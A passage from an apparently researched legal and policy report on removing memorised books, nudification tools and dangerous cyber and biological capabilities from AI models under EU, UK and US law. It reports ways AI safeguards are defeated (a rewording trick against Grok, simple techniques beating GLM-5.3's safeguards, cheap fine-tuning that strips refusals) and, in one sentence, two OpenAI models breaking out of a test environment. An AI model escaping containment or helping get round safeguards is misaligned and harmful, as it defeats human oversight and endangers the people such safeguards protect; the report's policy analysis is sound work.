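The location of the weights also matters. The Munich order on storage covers only infrastructure in Germany, so moving the weights abroad might avoid it, but the clinic would still have to prevent infringing answers to patients in Germany. In the English case, Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Stability imported the weights into the UK only for the downloadable version of its model. The web version ran on servers abroad, so it would presumably not be covered even if Getty won its appeal. Open weights would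 then carry a greater copyright risk than a closed service that uses the same model. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* says there is no good policy reason for this difference.

### Writing a notice that a repository can check

Someone who receives a notice about a pirated film can watch the film. A repository can't check weights that way, so the publisher needs to supply a test that the repository can repeat. For example:

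> The model at this address, version 2.1, reproduces our novel. With random sampling switched off, we gave it the first sentence of chapter one, and it produced 41 pages that match the printed edition almost word for word. We attach the prompt, the code and settings, and a comparison of the two texts. We have not licensed this use, and we believe in good faith that it is not authorised by the copyright owner, its agent or the law. The information in this notice is accurate and complete. We declare under penalty of perjury that we are authorised to act for the copyright owner.

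With a signature and contact details, this should satisfy both regimes. The publisher should list every web address where it has found the model, because a notice about the base model doesn't automatically cover derivatives on other pages.

The notice should also state how many attempts it took to produce each passage, because a repository that tries the prompt too few times may honestly reply that the test failed. In the Suno case, GEMA repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times to obtain its examples. The court didn't consider this steering, and it accepted one matching output per work as proof of memorisation. But if a passage appears once in 176 attempts on average, a repository that tries the prompt 20 times will miss it about 89% of the time. It would need more than 500 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

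### How repositories respond in practice

Hugging Face's content policy covers models, datasets and what people write on the site. Consent is a central value in the policy, and the company judges a model partly by where it came from and how people use it. The company publishes takedown notices in a collection on its site, so outsiders can compare complaints with results.

Takedown notices to hosts have had uneven results. In 2023 Hugging Face cut off access to Books3, a dataset of about 200,000 pirated books, after a copyright complaint. Models trained on the same kind of material remained available, including Llama models that can reproduce some of the books. Treating the dataset and the models differently is defensible if a model contains only patterns, but it is hard to reconcile with the Munich judgments. Response times also vary, with months of delay over models that generate sexual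 images of celebrities.

Sometimes a model's owner doesn't want it removed. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a leaked model belonging to the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak but didn't demand a takedown. He commented on the model's page, suggesting that the uploader consider crediting Mistral. Notice systems depend on somebody choosing to complain, so the absence of a complaint is weak evidence that a model is lawful.

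Gorwa and Veale's 2024 study offers the best explanation of why repositories struggle. They examined incidents at Hugging Face, GitHub (a software site) and Civitai (a site for image models), and argued that a model is both content and a tool. The publisher's complaint treats the model as content, because the book is allegedly in the file. The GPT-4chan dispute was largely about the model as a tool, because researchers objected to what people could do with it rather than to any single item stored in it.

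Takedown rules designed for content work badly when applied to tools. Article 16 requires a notice to give the exact location of illegal information, but a general-purpose model may produce illegal output only in response to certain prompts, and most of its users do nothing wrong. Removing the whole model to stop one passage is like withdrawing a photocopier because somebody copied a novel on it, unless the model itself contains the passage, which is roughly what the Munich court found. The London court's description of learned patterns is closer to treating the model as a tool.

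The platforms in the study had developed measures short of removal, such as restricting who could download a model. These measures work better against the misuse of a model than against memorised books. A repository could reduce misuse considerably by limiting a model to approved researchers, but each approved download would still include the publisher's novel.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

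Gorwa and Veale studied Hugging Face when it was independent. On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion, as Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) reported. Reports from the time describe the purchase as agreed but not completed.

Nvidia also develops models, as Morningstar's *Nvidia* notes, so the deal would put a developer and the largest model repository under common ownership. This changes little for models from other developers. Buying the repository doesn't make Nvidia responsible for how Meta trained Llama, and Hugging Face could still claim immunity for storing Llama.

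Nvidia's own models are a different case, because Article 6 gives a host no immunity for material from a user under its authority or control. It isn't clear how this applies when a parent company uploads a model to its subsidiary's site, but a court would probably be reluctant to let the group claim it didn't know what its own model contains. If the publisher complained to the repository about an Nvidia model, the complaint could also go straight to the people able to retrain it.

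Hugging Face's role could also change. According to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*, Nvidia promises more support for running and deploying models, and for safety and evaluation. The more often Hugging Face runs models itself, the more it resembles a managed model service, which has a weaker claim to immunity. Analysts quoted in the article are also watching whether the site stays open. A competitor that suspects Nvidia of removing its model for commercial reasons could at least use the statement of reasons under Article 17 to challenge the decision.

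## Removing models that make sexual images without consent

Suppose a woman finds that someone has used an AI tool to turn her holiday photograph into a nude. She wants the website showing the image to take it down. She may also want the tool gone, because it can make another image within a minute. Erasing her data from the model wouldn't help, since the model probably never learned anything about her. It needed only the photograph and a general ability to draw bodies.

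Takedown rules are much better suited to sexual images than to the AI tools that make them. The EU also has a rule for the tools, which has applied since 2 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to prohibit certain AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material.

### What the EU prohibits

The new Article 5(1)(ba) concerns realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without their explicit consent. It doesn't cover cartoons, or edits that don't change how much of the body an existing picture exposes, such as a new background. Article 5(1)(bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, and has no exception for consent.

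Article 5(1a) limits who is responsible. A provider may not place a system on the EU market or put it into service if either of these is true:

- making such material is the system's intended purpose
- the system's design, training or features make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

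Under the AI Act, a deployer (an organisation that uses the system in its work) breaches the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such material. Recital 12, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, adds that accidental generation doesn't breach the ban.

A company that builds a photo-editing app on somebody else's model and sells it under its own name is normally a provider under the AI Act. It needs adequate safeguards in its app whatever the model's developer did. An advertising agency that uses the app to retouch product photographs is a deployer under the Act, and can lawfully keep using it even if the app has no safeguards.

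The recital's example safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and letting people report misuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The recital also states that the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. Effective suppression is therefore enough, and no one has to make the model unlearn anything. This differs from the Munich view of copyright, under which an unlawful copy remains in the weights even if a filter blocks the output.

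A report of misuse can change a provider's legal position. On the natural reading, a system needs safeguards for both prevention and correction, so a provider with good filters can still break the ban if it has no working way to act on reports. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group worried about side effects for open-source AI, had proposed banning only systems with neither adequate safeguards nor corrective action. The final text is stricter and more useful to someone with a complaint.

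For large companies, the maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the lower figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000.

### Grok, where one group held every role

Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, is the simplest case because its developer, xAI, also ran it and, after buying X in March 2025, owned the platform where its answers appeared. Around the start of 2026, users found that they could reply to a photograph of a woman, or in some cases a child, with a request to undress the person, and Grok would post the resulting image publicly.

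On 9 January X restricted Grok's image generation on its network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing. Nobody had to forward a complaint to another company, and users had no copies of the image model that they could keep using without these restrictions.

The group held every role, which gave it the power to act but didn't ensure a quick or complete response. The first measure mostly changed who could make the images. The later restrictions also had gaps. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) mentions a rewording trick that got around Grok's safeguards. Under Recital 12, providers should correct reported ways around their safeguards.

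The new ban would cover only some of the unwanted images Grok generated. It excludes pictures of adults that reveal no intimate parts, so it would not cover an unwanted image of a woman in an opaque bikini, even if she finds it humiliating. She would have to rely on data protection law or on national rights over her own image, which the regulation leaves intact.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI models, is responsible for future complaints about Grok on X. Under the amended Article 75 of the AI Act, it has exclusive authority where one group developed both the model and the system, or where the system is part of a very large online platform. Grok on X meets both conditions. The Commission had already opened proceedings against X over Grok under the Digital Services Act in January 2026. Evidence gathered under one law can be used to enforce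 the other only if the company agrees, which could slow enforcement even when only one company is involved.

### The AI Forensics study of Hugging Face

On Hugging Face, the developer, host and deployer are usually different parties. Somebody can build a demo, called a Space, around another party's model, and Hugging Face runs the demo. Anyone can use a Space in a browser, and the site has about 1.5 million of them.

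*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examines the demos' safeguards, what the models could do, and what people asked for. To study the safeguards, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories on 25 June 2026. They then used a language model to read the source code of the nearly 500 Spaces that produced images or video. Only about 15 of these (3%) showed signs of checking the output, and none checked the user's prompt or photograph.

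The researchers then turned to the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain six-word instruction to undress that person. Seven of the nine did so. The researchers tested the underlying models, although some accounts describe this as a test of the Spaces. A Space with its own filter might have blocked the request, but the code audit suggests that few had one.

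To measure demand, the researchers ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week. Users received an error message instead of an image, and the researchers recorded 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Another AI model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 790 |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
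| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involving a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

Women were the targets of 95% of the requests to undress or sexualise somebody. So few requests involved anyone recognisable that a filter blocking celebrities' names and faces would have missed nearly all of them.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces as sexual. That is doubtful, because people who get an error may reword the request and try again, which would inflate the count. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the people pictured were real. But even if the true share were half as large, a developer or host could hardly call this misuse unforeseeable, and foreseeability is part of the legal test.

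### How Hugging Face and officials responded

AI Forensics gave Hugging Face its findings before publication. The magazine *WIRED* reported the company's reply, and Senator Maggie Hassan quoted that coverage in a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform wouldn't be technically possible.

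The technical point is partly valid, because each Space runs code that its author wrote and there may be no single place where the host can read every prompt. But the researchers inspected hundreds of Spaces with one language model, and Hugging Face could do the same. It could start with the most popular image editors and require a filter before running them. Most of the few Spaces with safeguards already use a ready-made checker for explicit images.

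In her letter of 30 July 2026, Hassan asked Hugging Face how many Spaces it had identified and removed, and whether it had ever tried to filter prompts or outputs. She also asked which parties are responsible for preventing misuse: the host, the Space's operator, the model's developer or any other service provider. She wanted answers by 20 August, but a senator's letter doesn't oblige a company to reply.

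Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, took the findings to the European Commission, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). She also referred them to Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal content, and to the media regulator Arcom.

When the ban took effect, the European Commission sent its first requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to its announcement *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Hugging Face was not on that list. This may be because the Commission sent the requests under the Digital Services Act, which gives it direct supervision mainly of very large platforms and search engines. National regulators normally supervise smaller hosts.

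It is too early to judge enforcement, but the first sign was poor. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that research for Green members of the European Parliament found nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites still online that afternoon. The ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, including more than six million from the EU. The EU had published the regulation on 24 July, so the sites' operators had four months to prepare.

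### Whether the ban covers a hosted demo

The ban applies to AI systems, and a model with a web interface is a system whether or not anyone calls it an app. The argument Stan reports, that a ban on apps misses tools further up the chain on Hugging Face, is therefore mostly wrong for demos. Whoever publishes a demo is normally its provider. That person may be anonymous or far from Europe, but the host can still switch the demo off.

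Hugging Face would be the provider of a demo it published under its own name. It probably doesn't become the provider of other people's demos just by supplying the computers they run on. Article 5 applies to whoever first places a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, and a company that only passes on somebody else's system does none of these. Recital 12 mentions monitoring misuse through a platform or web interface, but only for providers that keep effective control, and control alone doesn't make a host a provider.

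However, a host that runs the demo on its own machines and ranks it in search results does far more than store a file. A court might decide that the host has itself put the system into service, particularly if it chose to promote the demo.

Even if the host isn't a provider, the woman can send it a notice under the Digital Services Act. That law's definition of illegal content includes services that break EU law, so a demo that breaks the AI Act counts as illegal content. Product safety law also lets authorities order a website to remove content if nothing else would effectively eliminate a serious risk. The regulation gives the AI Office the same powers over the systems it supervises.

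### Weights, adapters and private users

A file of weights is a harder case because it may count as a model rather than a system. The AI Act's scope lists AI systems and general-purpose models separately, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. According to the Act's original preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. On that view, anyone who builds an app from the weights is a provider, but this ban does not cover a developer who published only the weights.

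Recital 12, however, suggests that an open release can be a system, because authorities are to consider a system's release strategy, "such as open-source releases", when they decide which corrections are reasonable. Many developers also publish code that runs the model in a few lines. A release is probably a system if it includes a working interface, and probably not if it is only the model file. The status of releases between these two will remain uncertain until a court or the Commission's guidelines settle it. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. An open-source licence makes no difference here, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices.

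If an open release is a system, its provider has an easier duty of correction than a company like xAI, because the provider can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. This could reward companies for giving up control. The duty of prevention limits that advantage, because safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them without significant technical modification. Training the model further on thousands of explicit pictures is surely a significant modification, but deleting the one line of code that calls a filter surely isn't. Downloading somebody else's ready-made adapter falls in between, since the user does almost nothing but the adapter's maker did real technical work. A cautious developer would keep explicit images out of the training data, so that no single deletion could restore the ability.

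The largest gap concerns adapters. *Deepfakes on Demand* identified almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models for making deepfakes, mostly of women, on two repositories. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The name of such an adapter may make its purpose obvious, but the adapter can't produce anything until somebody attaches it to a base model, so it's hard to call it a system. A hobbyist who uploads one may also fall outside the Act, because a product counts as placed on the market only if it's supplied as part of a commercial activity, whether or not it's free.

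A repository's own rules can fill this gap if it enforces them. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site that were explicitly for making pornographic images of female celebrities, although Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content without consent. Data protection law may also apply to a repository that hosts a model built around a named person.

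The AI Act's ban on use doesn't ordinarily apply to a man who uses AI at home to make a nude image of a colleague without consent. The Act doesn't count someone as a deployer if they use a system for a personal, non-professional activity. Criminal law is a safer basis for prosecuting him than arguing that the ban applies because a crime is never purely personal. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime by June 2027 to create such images and then share them with the public, but it doesn't require them to punish someone who makes an image and keeps it. The tool's provider must meet the AI Act's requirements even when the user breaks no law.

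### The American rule on published images

Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act of 2025 has required websites and apps that mainly carry users' content to remove an intimate image published without consent, including a realistic AI fake, within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The request must be written and signed, identify the image well enough for the platform to find it, state a good-faith belief that the person shown didn't consent, and include contact details. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule, and knowingly publishing such images can be a crime.

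The 48-hour limit is much clearer than the Digital Services Act's requirement to act promptly, but it applies to images, not to the models that made them. If a model's page on a repository displays a fake nude of the woman as an example, she can ask for that picture's removal, provided the law covers the repository, but the model can stay. A demo that sends its output only to the person who asked for it may never publish an image for her to report. If someone uses the model to make a slightly different picture the next day, she has to send another request because the new picture isn't an identical copy.

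In Grok's case, the law would require X to remove each reported image from the network, but not to stop Grok from making more. The EU ban addresses the making of new images but sets no deadline for taking down an individual picture. A woman whose image is on an American platform with European users may need both laws.

### The British offence for child abuse tools

The UK has taken a more direct approach to tools for making child sexual abuse images. The Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply such a tool, with a maximum sentence of five years. Its definition included programs and electronic information made or adapted for creating these images, which is broad enough to cover model weights and adapters on their own. A private person could commit the offence just by possessing such a tool.

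The drawback is that the offence does not cover a general-purpose image model that can produce child abuse material but that nobody made or adapted for that purpose. The EU's test of foreseeable results and missing safeguards suits such a model better, provided the model is part of a system. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) calls for governments to set clear standards so that developers build in safety before release. The foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, also offers to help audit models before and after launch.

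Testing whether a model makes child abuse images is legally difficult because a successful test can create an illegal image. The EU regulation allows authorities and safety researchers to run such tests, but only where national law provides a defence. The usual advice to attach a repeatable test to a removal request therefore doesn't apply. Someone who suspects that a model makes these images should give the model's address to the police or a hotline, and shouldn't try to reproduce the output or send copies to the host.

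For an adult whose image somebody has faked, the right first step depends on what she has found.

| What she has found | Whom to contact first | Basis for the request |
|---|---|---|
| A fake image on a website | The website | A Digital Services Act notice in the EU; a Take It Down Act request in the US |
| An app or demo that makes such images | Its provider, and the app store or host | Article 5(1)(ba) in the EU, with a complaint to the national authority or AI Office if they don't act |
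| An adapter built around her | The repository | The repository's content policy and, in the EU, data protection law |
| A general image model with weak safeguards | The developer | Article 5(1)(ba) if the release counts as a system; otherwise mostly a request for a safer version |

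## Removing dangerous technical knowledge when nobody files a request

The security agency in the clinic example has concluded that the base model gives real help with making a biological weapon. It wants the developer to remove that ability and the repository to stop offering the model until then. But the model holds no data about the agency and has copied nothing the agency owns, so the laws that help the patient and the publisher give the agency very little legal basis for these demands.

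### Why erasure and takedown law rarely help

The right to erasure belongs to the person the data describes, so it doesn't cover instructions for growing a pathogen, which aren't about any person. Copyright protects the wording of a laboratory manual but not the method it explains, so even the manual's publisher couldn't demand that the method be removed from a model. Anyone who files a notice under the Digital Services Act has to explain why the material is illegal, but much dangerous technical knowledge is legal to publish. Virologists describe in journals how viruses infect cells, and security researchers publish software flaws so that others will fix them. A model may be more dangerous than any of its sources because it can combine them and help a user who gets stuck, but few laws treat the combination differently from the parts.

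Some laws do restrict dangerous technical knowledge. Governments can restrict classified information, and export controls cover some technical data that isn't already public. US federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the knowledge to be used for a violent crime or knows that the learner intends to use it for one. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise distributing programs designed or adapted mainly for attacking computer systems, but only if the distributor intends them to be used for such attacks.

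These offences fit a general-purpose model badly, because its developer usually lacks the intent they require. They fit a derivative better if its uploader advertises it for breaking into other people's networks, and a notice to a European host could then cite them. The uploader might still answer that the model is for authorised security testing, which is legal.

### What the AI Act requires of the developer

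The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty that doesn't depend on a request. It sets basic duties for the provider of any general-purpose AI model and heavier ones if the model poses "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to tell which duties apply, mainly from the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

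A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider must document the model, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. By the usual rule of thumb, training the base model in the clinic example took 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 3.6 × 10^25, so the presumption applies. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the heavier duties apply unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as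 posing systemic risk if the model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced.

The provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and misuse.

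Open-source developers are exempt from some of the basic paperwork, but the European Commission says this exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

None of these duties mentions removing knowledge. The developer must reduce the risk, which according to the Act's preamble includes help with weapons and cyberattacks, but can choose how. It might filter biology out of the training data, try unlearning, put a filter on its own service or keep the weights private. For open-weight models, filtering the training data has proved more durable than unlearning.

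A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by justifying another approach. Signatories must examine four risks in every case, including help with cyberattacks and help with biological and similar weapons. Before release, a signatory must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, reduce the risk or hold the model back. For a model already on the market, the options include withdrawal and recall. Under the code, safeguards should also withstand attempts to defeat them, including by fine-tuning, so a developer that publishes its weights can't satisfy the code with only a filter on its own website.

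Someone inside the company must also be accountable for these decisions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a signatory must assign: oversight, ownership of the risk, support and monitoring, and assurance. The signatory must describe this arrangement in its safety framework. An agency writing to the developer can therefore ask for whoever owns the biological risk, a more promising contact than customer service.

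### What the Commission can order since August 2026

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the EU market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require corrective measures. 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that these measures include making a provider take a model off the market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

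The security agency can't exercise these powers, but it can ask the AI Office to use them. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach through a public form. Companies that build on a model have a separate channel, so the consultancy or the clinic could report that the developer gave them inadequate documentation. Staff and contractors of AI companies can report confidentially through a whistleblower tool.

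A good complaint would give the model's exact version, describe the ability in general terms, and show how much better people do with the model than with a search engine. That comparison matters because the developer's most likely defence is that the information is already public. The agency can offer to share the dangerous answers through a secure channel, but it shouldn't paste them into a web form.

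The AI Office has begun enforcement by requesting information from providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler represents such providers and had found the office very cooperative until then. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, has urged the office to use its powers more actively. After OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, he complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

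Even an order to withdraw the clinic's base model wouldn't reach copies on private machines, but it could help get the model removed from the repository. The repository's operator might reasonably answer the agency's first notice that it can't judge whether the model is illegal. That answer would be much harder to defend if the agency sent a copy of a Commission order.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

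The consultancy is a downstream modifier because it has changed the developer's model. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third as much computing as went into the original model.

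| | Operations | Compared with the clinic's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | 3.6 × 10^25 | 150,000 times as much |
| One-third threshold | 1.2 × 10^25 | 50,000 times as much |
| Threshold if the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 14,000 times as much |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 2.4 × 10^20 | |

The last figure is 6 × 400 billion × 100 million. To cross the threshold with the same model, the consultancy would have to train on five trillion tokens, equivalent to the records of 50,000 such clinics. If the base model cost $120 million, as estimated earlier, the computing would cost around $40 million. The third row applies when a modifier can't find out how much computing the developer used. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the threshold is then a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk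 and a third of 10^23 for others.

The rule applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that when the original developer fine-tunes its own model, the result is legally still part of the same model, however much computing the fine-tuning takes, so the developer can't escape its duties by calling the next version a new product. An outsider that crosses the threshold takes on duties only for its modification.

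If a developer has clearly excluded use of its model in the EU, for example in the licence, and a company builds the model into a product for the EU market, the company becomes the model's provider. In the clinic example, the consultancy or the clinic could then have a provider's duties for a 400-billion-parameter model that it didn't train and knows little about. Whoever chooses the model should check the licence for such an exclusion first.

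### When a small change removes the safeguards

The one-third rule sensibly spares thousands of companies like the consultancy. Companies can estimate training computation, which reflects both a model's size and the amount of its training data, but the Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It is a particularly poor measure of a change that removes a model's refusals without adding abilities. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that somebody could strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model for a few thousand dollars of computing. If that cost $4,000, the consultancy would have to spend 10,000 times as much to reach the threshold.

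The Commission seems unlikely to act against a small modifier for removing a model's safeguards. In its summary of its guidelines, it describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third mark. The guidelines don't bind a court, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them. It could still be argued that whoever removes the safeguards becomes a provider without passing that mark, because the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, and a model that helps anyone who asks is surely riskier than one that usually refuses. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission means to judge such changes case by case.

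It might also achieve little. The Commission limits a modifier's duties mainly to documenting the changes and any new training data. Unless the duties for systemic risk also applied in full, a person who removed a model's safeguards could comply by accurately documenting the removal. Many people who do this publish under pseudonyms, and a fine based on turnover would do little to deter a hobbyist who earns nothing from the model.

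That leaves the original developer, which must assess risks from how people use its model, and removing the safeguards is a foreseeable use of open weights. The Commission could therefore ask why the developer released weights that held the dangerous knowledge. This is a better question than who removed the safeguards, because the developer was the last party that could act on every copy. The repository has no duty under this part of the Act unless it also provides the model.

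The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent takes a different approach to the same problem. The test is whether a user could defeat the safeguards without significant technical modification. No equivalent test exists for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

### State laws in the US

No US federal statute imposes comparable duties, but three states have passed laws on frontier models, the largest and most advanced AI models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) is the source for New York's dates and duties, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) is the source for those of the Illinois audits.

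| Law | Applies from | Whom it mainly binds | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
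| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

California's threshold is ten times the EU's. The clinic's base model, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, exceeds the EU threshold but falls well short of California's, so its developer would have duties under EU law but none under SB 53. Even for a larger model, SB 53 doesn't count a risk from information the model gives out if similar information is publicly accessible elsewhere, so the security agency would have to show that the model provides something public sources don't.

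All three laws regulate developers, so a repository or cloud company has no duties under them for models that other companies trained. They almost never cover fine-tuners either. California's definition of a developer covers a person who has used, or intends to use, computing on the required scale, so somebody who spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning another company's model doesn't qualify.

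Foreign developers are not exempt, because coverage depends on size and revenue. But a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in the US, and an open-weight developer can have millions of American users without either. Many such developers may also earn less than $500 million, because they give their models away.

None of these laws lets the agency demand that a developer remove anything. But if a large developer has promised in its framework to test for biological risk or to withhold certain weights, SB 53 requires it to keep that promise, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

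### Models without safeguards on Hugging Face

Without a clear legal duty, the repository's own rules matter more. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) investigated how the largest repository applies its rules. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. This number alone is a poor measure of danger, because uploaders choose the labels and many of the models may be too weak to help with a serious attack.

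Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without safeguards will often do these things if asked, but that doesn't prove anyone designed it to. In early October the company removed a derivative of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber operations. Other models with similar advertising stayed online, including some from the same uploader. Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed only that one.

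If Hugging Face was relying on the model's description, uploaders can easily evade the rule by describing their models more discreetly. Testing what each model does would be fairer but would take more work. The company could start with derivatives of the few base models that are capable enough to be dangerous.

GLM-5.3 is one of those. Its developer, Zhipu AI, is known outside China as Z.ai and also helped write the framework on open-weight risk by Tse and colleagues. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would delay publishing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and would give only selected security partners access in the meantime. So Z.ai recognised the danger while it still controlled every copy.

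The delay doesn't seem to have achieved much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model for Anthropic that September and found that it could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the test, but none of them worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Stokel-Walker adds that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

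A 12% success rate is less reassuring than it may sound, because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give a 72% chance of at least one success. They probably aren't independent, since some flaws are much harder to exploit than others, so the chance of success for any one flaw could be far higher or lower.

Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it gains if customers distrust open ones. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had reached a compatible conclusion twelve days earlier, when it called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

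### Whether repositories should remove these models

Defenders of unrestricted models point out that people other than attackers need answers about attacks. Someone testing a hospital's network has to know how an intruder would get in, and a model that refuses to discuss it is useless for the job. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". The same developer says that most demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). That would be hard to verify, because people don't have to give a reason when they download a model from a repository.

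Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest case for open models is that they keep power from concentrating in a few companies, according to newsroomamerica.com's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). This political argument supports publishing weights in general more than it supports hosting a particular derivative that somebody has advertised for crime.

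There has also been less evidence of actual harm than some people predicted. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that little had visibly changed in the month since Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. After a wave of critical software flaws came to light later that month, he largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but admitted to being nervous. He pointed out that an attack involves several steps. Researchers at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, but a real attacker would still have to get people to visit the site.

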